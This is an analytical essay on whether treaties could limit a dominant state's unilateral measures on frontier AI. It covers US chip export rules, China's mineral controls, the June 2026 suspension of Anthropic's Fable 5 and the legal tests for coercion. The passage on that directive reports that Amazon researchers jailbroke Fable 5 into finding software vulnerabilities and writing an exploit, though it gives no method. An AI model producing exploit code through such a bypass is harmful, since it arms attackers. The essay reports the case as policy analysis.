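# Treaties to limit a dominant state's unilateral measures on frontier AI

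## How a dominant state can restrict or condition access to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. Most other countries depend on those companies for access and on a few foreign suppliers for the chips that run the models. A state is dominant when its control of models, chips or materials lets it deny others something they cannot soon replace. A unilateral measure is a restriction or condition that it imposes without the agreement of the states affected. A treaty could in principle limit such measures, much as trade treaties limit tariffs, but its drafters would first have to identify the forms they take. The US government has used both bans on chip shipments and a private letter to a single software company, and a clause written against the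 first might not cover the second.

The supply chain for frontier AI has several chokepoints, and no single state controls all of them. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips that train and run frontier models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of those chips. A handful of companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the chipmaking machines. China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers need in small amounts and cannot easily replace. Data centres are more scattered. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly to rent out computing power to Chinese firms that could not buy the chips themselves. The last link in the chain is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that,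 with the model's architecture, make up the working model. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models to themselves, and customers use the models over the internet. Many Chinese developers publish their weights instead, and nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded.

### Licences, caps and charges on chips

The basic American instrument is the licence requirement. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations, which forbid sending controlled items abroad, or to foreigners, without a licence. The review policy determines how restrictive a requirement is. Officials refuse almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" they may grant a licence and may attach conditions.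 BIS can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the licence requirement.

BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to China in October 2022. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), a further requirement dating from 17 November 2023 covers any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), even if the subsidiary taking delivery is elsewhere. China is in this group, so a Chinese-owned data centre in a friendly country needs a licence, as one in Shanghai does.

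A second instrument, the foreign direct product rule, extends American licence requirements to goods made abroad with US technology. A chip that never enters the United States can need an American licence because it was made with American tools or software. The rule gives Washington leverage over foreign factories, but its allies have leverage too. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that using the rule broadly would be diplomatically and strategically risky, and that if Washington restricted Japan and the Netherlands too, they might stop cooperating on the controls that keep chipmaking equipment out of China.

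The most ambitious American attempt to ration access was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last days. It sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries stayed cut off. All other countries, including Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India, went into a middle group with caps. According to the Carnegie analysis, each middle-group country could receive the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, and could double that figure by signing an agreement with the US government. Small buyers had an exemption of about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year. The large American cloud companies could obtain trusted status, which let them exceed the caps but put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group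 country. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, which companies could export only to entities headquartered in the allied group, and under strict cybersecurity standards.

The caps restricted access to chips, but a government could get more by making a deal with Washington. The rule did not say how a country could join the top group, and a Carnegie paper counted this omission among the rule's mistakes.

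The rule never took practical effect. It was formally effective from 13 January 2025, with compliance generally due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, eighteen months later. Until then, the published regulations contained caps that nobody applied alongside older restrictions that BIS still applied, and BIS had to issue guidance on 31 May 2026 to distinguish them. Anyone applying a treaty based only on published rules would have both overstated and understated the restrictions in force.

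Washington has also sold relief from its own controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to fall just under the earlier limits. By July the government had reversed course and promised licences, and in August the press reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. Liberal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report of December 2025, places the reversal in the context of China's new restrictions on rare earths, which global technology companies rely on. If that account is right, Washington traded away the H20 restriction in bargaining with China.

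The stronger H200 followed the same path, with more conditions. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved customers in China in return for a charge of 25 per cent, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian trade report. (The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal basis of any such charge matters.) On 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the main conditions: the exporter must certify that enough supply remains for US buyers, a third party in the United States must test the chips, and there must be checks on customers and safeguards against remote use by others. ServerNews reports that the Chinese government asked its technology companies to hold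 off ordering while regulators decided how many domestic chips H200 buyers would also have to take. In December 2026 Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

### China's controls

China's strongest instrument is its control over exports of raw materials at the start of the supply chain. Its Ministry of Commerce has required export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, since August 2023, and it added seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it claimed authority over goods made outside China that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with individual review of supplies destined for advanced chips or for AI with potential military use. This is similar in form to the foreign direct product rule, because the licence requirement follows an input into goods made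 in other countries.

Beijing suspended the October rules for a year as part of its autumn 2025 truce with Washington. In return, BIS suspended a September 2025 rule that had extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to their subsidiaries. That suspension runs from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

There is much less evidence that China limits access to its own models. It has had a legal basis for such limits since 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports. In July 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, described both governments as tightening their control over frontier models, and an opinion column in The Blaze, *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), said that Beijing was reportedly preparing to restrict overseas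 access to its most advanced systems. Neither article establishes that a restriction exists. Any restriction would affect only future or unpublished models, because the weights of many Chinese models are already in circulation.

### The directive of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, American controls worked mainly on chips. That changed with an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a given kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had fairly regularly sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop shipments to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head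 of BIS, explained the advantage of these letters to a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two models on Tuesday 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The company received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals inside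 or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, writes in its commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the directive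 took it away within days.

Anthropic and the government agree that someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") but disagree about how much it mattered. The government's version comes largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak; the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model; Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the technique gave a user the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler later told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center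 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Its fuller account at the end of the month, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), conceded that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

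Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. Still, the government published no technical evidence against them, and Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony about where the risk assessment came from. If the comparison with other models holds, the directive denied foreigners very little that they could not get from systems the government did not restrict.

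On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the two weeks of work had gone to ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

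In his letter withdrawing the licence requirement, Lutnick lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserves the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or the company falls short. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Foreign users, whose access was at issue, were not party to any of this. The requirement proved quick and easy to use, and the government gave up nothing by lifting it. Whether a treaty should class such a measure as coercive is a separate question.

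### Is remote use of a model an export?

The directive relied on a power over exports, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer. The model's weights stay on the company's servers.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports that serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce invoked it against all foreign nationals everywhere, without explaining in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits a new AI model better, but it does not settle whether access to the model is an export.

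The government needed the "deemed export" rule in § 734.13(b) of the regulations to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code.

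That comparison is aimed at the government's best argument, which is distillation. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. On this view, access gradually gives away the technology. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer might also count as technology in its own right if it helped somebody build a controlled cyber tool, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify controlling dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that the company's filters could not stop those answers, a factual point the parties disputed. Controlling the weights themselves would be the easiest to justify legally but the least useful here, because it would affect Anthropic's foreign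 employees and hardly any of its customers.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). The Californian company's software relies on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the complaint asked the court to set the directive aside and argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic did not join the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on 31 July that Legion had dropped the case once access returned. If the government lifts a measure within three weeks, a judge may not have time to rule on it.

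A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would answer much of the question by adding "remote access" to the list of things BIS may control. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsors had Chinese firms renting American chips in mind, but the definition refers to "a foreign person" and "an item" without naming countries or chips. It could therefore reach a German company's use of an American model if the model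 counts as an item.

The Remote Access Security Act weakens the case for the June directive, since the House would hardly have needed to create a power that BIS already had. BIS's own guidance on cloud services makes it hard to argue that the House was only spelling out an existing power, as legislatures sometimes do for safety's sake. The bill had still not cleared the Senate on 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence legislation, named in Eastland's report as the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act.

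### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) made the unusual remark in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement inside the government over whether to issue it.

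The rule's main provision is a new § 744.24, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with a parent there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's conversion of this threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres and includes access through a middleman. A foreign operator that starts renting out this much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips are delivered also needs American permission, even though it already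 owns the equipment. Operators who were doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, subject to reporting. A Malaysian company in Johor therefore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American company there can receive without one.

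WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. The bureau had earlier advised that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. According to the *Toaster* article, BIS now maintains that renting computing capacity to Chinese firms has been unlawful since 2023.

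The 2023 licence requirement and the January 2026 H200 review policy still apply to chips bound for China, though the AI Overwatch Act may soon override the review policy. The November rule covers chips and servers. It also rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and with it the only control BIS had written for model weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release, but expressly creates no mandatory licence. When a member of Congress asked in July what would happen if the next company declined the invitation, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

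## Which measures a treaty should count as coercive

A government can use the same licence requirement for four purposes. It can deny a rival a capability, as Washington did when it restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. It can regulate a dangerous product, which is how US officials justified the June 2026 directive. It can bargain over price, as Washington did when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China for a 25 per cent charge. Or it can press another state to change its policy. A measure is coercive when a state uses it, or threatens to use it, to change another state's policy choices, so a treaty against coercion should target that use and mostly leave the other three alone.

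The simplest way to tell these uses apart is by what would get the restriction lifted. Under a policy of denial, the target country can do nothing except stop being a rival. Product regulation can be satisfied by fixing the product, a price dispute can be settled by paying, and policy pressure ends when a foreign parliament or government changes course. The political scientist Daniel Drezner includes such a condition in his definition of economic coercion, in which a government disrupts trade, or threatens to, unless the target gives in to "an articulated demand". Székely (2024), a legal scholar, quotes this definition in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing* and argues that Western governments call their own chip controls defensive and similar Chinese controls coercive. He has a point about the labels, but the October 2022 controls came with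 no demand that China could have met to end them, so they fall outside the definition he quotes.

Governments also change what they use a measure for. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients for international security, from trade sanctions, which single out a state to change its behaviour. In a June 2026 paper, it found that the United States and China had both blurred this distinction. The Trump administration had used export controls as leverage in trade talks, and China had used them to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. The H20 restriction began as denial and reportedly became a bargain over revenue within months, so a treaty body that classified it in the spring of 2025 would have had to reclassify it that summer. The treaty should therefore let members ask for a new ruling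 whenever the conditions for lifting a measure change.

### How far general international law goes

Customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states and binds them without a treaty, already obliges states not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. In 1970 the UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration extended this duty to economic measures that coerce a state into "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights". Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves, and lawyers disagree about whether that passage describes existing law.

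The leading judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), suggests that customary international law forbids very little. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 over its support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. It also complained of economic measures. The United States had stopped aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, embargoed all trade. The Court explained that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion on matters that another state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It found, by twelve votes to three, that arming and training the contras met that description. It said, with almost no reasoning, that it could not regard the economic measures as a breach of the duty of non-intervention, and added that a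 state need not go on trading longer than it sees fit unless it has promised to.

The United States had made such a promise in a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with Nicaragua. According to its own summary, the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the embargo, along with the armed attacks, breached Article XIX of that treaty. The embargo breached the treaty even though it was lawful under customary international law. This is the strongest legal argument for a treaty on frontier AI, because a country that loses access without one has very little law to invoke.

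The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), takes a stricter view, treating the 1970 passage in its preamble as binding customary law. It describes coercion as unlawful when a country uses trade or investment restrictions to get another country to do something that it has no duty to do and that falls within its sovereignty, if the pressure is serious enough. This is hard to reconcile with the 1986 judgment, since a total embargo is among the most serious forms of economic pressure. The EU also has an interest in its reading, because international law lets a state suspend its own obligations in response only if the other side has acted unlawfully.

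Székely would go further and treat severe economic pressure as "force" under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because that article, unlike Article 46, does not specify "armed force". The drafting history is against him, since the San Francisco conference rejected a Brazilian proposal in 1945 to include economic measures. His reading also has an alarming consequence, which he acknowledges. If an embargo is force, its target may claim a right to respond with weapons. Lawyers discussed that argument as a justification for a proposed American military response to the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74. The United States, then the embargo's target, held that the UN declarations prohibited economic coercion.

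### The votes on "unilateral coercive measures"

The United States now votes against resolutions on coercive measures. In June 2025 the General Assembly voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to create an annual day against "unilateral coercive measures", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Proclaims 4 December International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures*. Those who use the phrase apply it mainly to sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. That November, fewer countries opposed a resolution on economic coercion against developing countries, which the Assembly's economic committee adopted by 123 to 15, with 39 abstentions, according to a United Nations record.

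The supporters in June were mostly developing countries, along with China and Russia. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that such measures restrict access to food, medicines and medical equipment. Venezuela called them an attack on a state's right to choose its economic system. China objected that they bypass the Security Council and put one country's domestic law above international law. Malaysia, speaking for the South-East Asian states, objected that governments often impose them without consulting anyone. These complaints concern effect, purpose and procedure, and a treaty could base a test of coercion on any of the three.

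On the other side, the United States defended sanctions as a response to terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The EU said that its own measures target particular actors and spare food and medicine. Canada pointed out that several supporters of the resolution impose sanctions themselves. That charge fits China well. In October 2026 China's ambassador read out a statement for 28 countries that counted tariffs as a tool of unilateral coercion, according to Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026), which mentions no export controls on raw materials.

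These votes are weak evidence of a legal rule, because the states most able to impose such measures reject it. The June resolution also doesn't settle which measures are unlawful. It urged states to refrain from unilateral measures "not in accordance with international law", but the two sides disagree about which measures those are.

Even the largest of these majorities has shrunk. The United Nations reported that the Assembly's annual call to end the US embargo on Cuba passed by 187 to 2 in 2024 and by 165 to 7 in 2025. In October 2026 the vote was 130 to 17, with 25 abstentions. Bloomberg's *US Wins Over 23 More Countries in UN Vote Against Cuba Embargo* describes an unusually public American campaign before the vote. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea all switched to abstaining. An AI treaty would need middle powers like these, so its drafters would be wise to avoid the phrase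 "unilateral coercive measures".

### The European definition

Article 2 of the Anti-Coercion Instrument is worded more precisely. Under its first paragraph, a non-EU country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the Union or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act, and thereby interferes in its legitimate sovereign choices. Article 3 defines the terms broadly. A "measure" can be an omission, which would cover a licence application that officials leave unanswered, and a "particular act" can be just a statement of position.

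The measure must also be attributable to the state. An American developer that keeps a model out of Europe because it dislikes European regulation is making a business decision, but if it keeps the model out on its government's instructions, the preamble treats the decision as the government's act. Attribution matters for AI because the US government often deals with developers informally, as in its voluntary scheme for seeing models before release.

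The second paragraph of Article 2 lists what the EU's institutions must take into account:

- the severity, duration and breadth of the measure, and the pressure it creates;
- any pattern of similar interference, including against other countries;
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the country acts on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter through international coordination or adjudication.

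The definition therefore depends on the measure's purpose, with effect and procedure as supporting evidence. The regulation assigns no weights to the factors, and the EU, as the injured party, decides how much each one counts. A treaty could use the same wording, but a more neutral body would need to apply it.

### Three tests on four cases

Under a purpose test, a measure is coercive if it aims to change a choice that belongs to another state. Under an effect test, it is coercive if it does serious harm that the other state cannot soon avoid by buying elsewhere. Under a procedure test, a state breaches the treaty if it acts without notice, written reasons, consultation and published conditions for lifting the measure, regardless of the measure's aim or harm.

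Two of the cases below are real, and two are hypothetical. In the first hypothetical case, Washington grants a chip licence only if the buyer's country invests in the United States. In the second, it cuts off access to AI models as a measure against another country's AI law.

| Case | Purpose test | Effect test | Procedure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Not coercive on the known facts | Borderline: broad but short | Breach |
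| Diffusion Rule caps | Coercive in part | Coercive for large buyers, but only once in force | Mostly passes |
| Licence conditional on investment | Depends on the baseline | Not coercive | Passes if both sides sign |
| Cut-off aimed at an AI law | Coercive, if the aim is provable | Misses a threat that succeeds | Passes with notice and reasons |

Under a purpose test, the June directive looks like product regulation, because it made demands of Anthropic and required nothing of foreign governments. But the letter did not explain the security concern, so a foreign government could not have confirmed that purpose while the directive was in force. The effect test gives no clear answer, because the directive's effects were broad but brief. The directive clearly fails the procedure test, because it took effect at once and left no time to consult the governments whose citizens lost access.

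The Diffusion Rule is nearly the reverse. BIS published the caps well before companies had to comply, so under a procedure test there would be little to object to except the missing criteria for joining the top group, even though the rule rationed chips for most countries. The rationing would matter under an effect test, but a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents is tight for India and irrelevant to a country that wants 5,000. The rule also never took practical effect, so any harm came from uncertainty. Under a purpose test, the basic cap counts as denial because it was intended to keep chips from reaching China through third countries. The offer to double the cap for governments that signed an agreement with Washington is a demand on policy, and whether it is coercive depends on the agreement's terms.

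The investment condition is harder, because nearly all trade bargaining consists of conditional offers. A purpose test that covered every condition would forbid ordinary trade deals, in which one side lowers a tariff if the other opens a market. Philosophers usually separate threats from offers by a baseline, so that a threat leaves the target worse off than it would otherwise have been, while an offer adds an option. If a country has never bought advanced chips, a licence tied to investment is an offer. If it has already built data centres around American chips and Washington then adds the condition to the next delivery, the licence is closer to a threat. An effect test misses this difference because the chips arrive in both cases, and a procedure test misses it because the buyer's government signs the deal in both. The treaty would have to set the baseline itself, most simply by treating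 existing supply on existing terms as what a buyer may expect.

A cut-off aimed at another country's AI law is the case a treaty most needs to cover. Suppose the US tells the EU that European companies will lose access to the best American models unless the EU suspends part of its AI Act. A purpose test would cover this threat. An effect test would fail if the threat worked, because the EU would suspend the law, access would continue and there would be no harm to measure. Székely, drawing on Drezner, notes that coercion often shapes a state's conduct in ways that seldom become public. A procedure test would be even worse, because an ultimatum with six months' notice and full written reasons would pass it.

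Purpose is hard to prove because an official who wants to punish a foreign law can cite a security risk instead. A tribunal would have to infer the aim from circumstantial evidence, such as a licence refusal that follows a vote in a foreign parliament, or a restriction that spares countries posing the same security risk but with friendlier laws. The best treaty would probably define coercion by purpose, set a minimum effect to exclude trivial cases, and separately require states to give notice and reasons. If a state refused to give reasons, the tribunal could presume a coercive aim until the state showed otherwise. The June directive would have breached the duty to give reasons, but the government could still have rebutted the presumption by showing its evidence to the tribunal in confidence.

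### Coercion for the sake of safety

The hardest case is a state that openly presses another to change its policy for a good reason. Suppose a country permits the training of a model that its neighbours believe could help terrorists to make a pathogen, and a state that supplies its chips cuts off the supply until the training stops. Under the purpose test, this is coercion. Under the European definition it might not be, because "legitimate concern" is one of the factors, and the preamble's examples include peace and security, human rights and climate change. AI safety is not among them, though the list is open-ended. This factor is difficult to apply because governments disagree about which AI risks are real.

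The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty that depends on this kind of pressure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, and monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in monitored facilities. The training limit is low by current standards. The draft estimates that gpt-oss-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, took about five times as much computation, so a middle power that trained a national model of that size would break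 the rule.

Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment from the start. Article XII of the draft also allows members to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, they must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, must stop once the threat is gone, and must not be a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, this body would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. If that rule covers these reviews,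 either country could block a finding against itself.

The case for such powers rests on MIRI's view that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. A government that doubts MIRI's view would see the draft as giving two dominant states a permanent right to decide who may train a large model.

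A non-coercion treaty could coexist with the MIRI agreement among states that joined both. The EU defines coercion as demanding something that the other state has no duty to do, and a member of the MIRI agreement would have accepted the duty to stop. The two treaties would need only a clause saying which one prevails, because a non-coercion treaty might permit the retaliation that Article XII of the MIRI agreement forbids. The treaties would conflict over a state that joined only the non-coercion treaty. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not consented to it, so the coalition would be using its control of chips to make that state give up lawful research.

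A safety clause could narrow the conflict by allowing economic pressure only under certain conditions. The pressure might have to target a defined activity, restrict only the inputs to that activity, and rest on evidence that the accusing state has shown to a body whose decisions it cannot veto. A supplier could then withhold training chips but could not cut off a country's hospitals from existing models. The clause should also require the supplier to apply the same limit at home. The MIRI draft would meet this requirement, since it binds American and Chinese developers too, but the June directive would not, because by its terms it restricted only foreigners. Without these conditions, any government could avoid the treaty's limits by calling a cut-off a safety measure.

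### Strikes and sabotage

No safety clause could authorise force, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The two recognised exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on self-defence and argues that the speed of the threat may require members to act first. Many governments accept a right to strike first against an imminent attack. But training a model is not an attack, and a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous system is far from an imminent one. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These precedents do not show that the law allows such actions.

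The ban on the use of force also covers covert action. In the Nicaragua case, the Court rejected the American plea of collective self-defence by twelve votes to three. It held the United States responsible for mines that people in the pay of a US agency had laid in Nicaraguan ports and for attacks on oil installations that American agents had helped to plan, and it treated both as unlawful force. The same rule would apply to a state that hired agents to blow up a data centre. The law on cyber operations is less settled. An operation that physically wrecks equipment is probably a use of force, but one that only corrupts a training run may not be, though it could still breach the duty of non-intervention.

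The lawful route for the MIRI coalition would be a Security Council resolution. The United States and China would not veto their own plan, but the other permanent members, Russia, France and Britain, each could. The two governments cannot replace that vote with a treaty between themselves, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under any other agreement.

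## Why a dominant state might agree to be bound

A treaty against coercion limits the dominant state most, since it has the most ways to coerce others. The usual argument for signing one anyway starts from hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner after it has become dependent. A country that has built its hospitals' software around American models is in a weak position when Washington changes the terms. If its government expects this, it may pay for a worse system of its own, or buy from China, before it becomes dependent. The dominant state then loses the sale and the influence that comes with it. It could keep both by making a credible commitment to restraint, which is a promise that others believe because the state could not break it or would be worse off if it did.

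The market at stake is large. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist leader reprinted in The Straits Times. But the argument fails if partners cannot afford an alternative however much they fear hold-up, if the dominant state cares more about leverage than about sales, or if nobody believes its promise.

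### An example with numbers

Suppose that relying on foreign AI is worth 100 to a partner country, or 80 after it pays a fee of 20. Its own system would be worth 70, but a hurried replacement built after it had come to depend on the foreign supplier would be worth only 30. Once dependent, it would therefore accept losing up to 50 more rather than leave. Let p be the chance that the supplier extracts that 50, in money or policy concessions. Relying on the supplier is then worth 80 − 50p on average, which exceeds 70 only if p is below 0.2, so the partner relies on the supplier only in that case.

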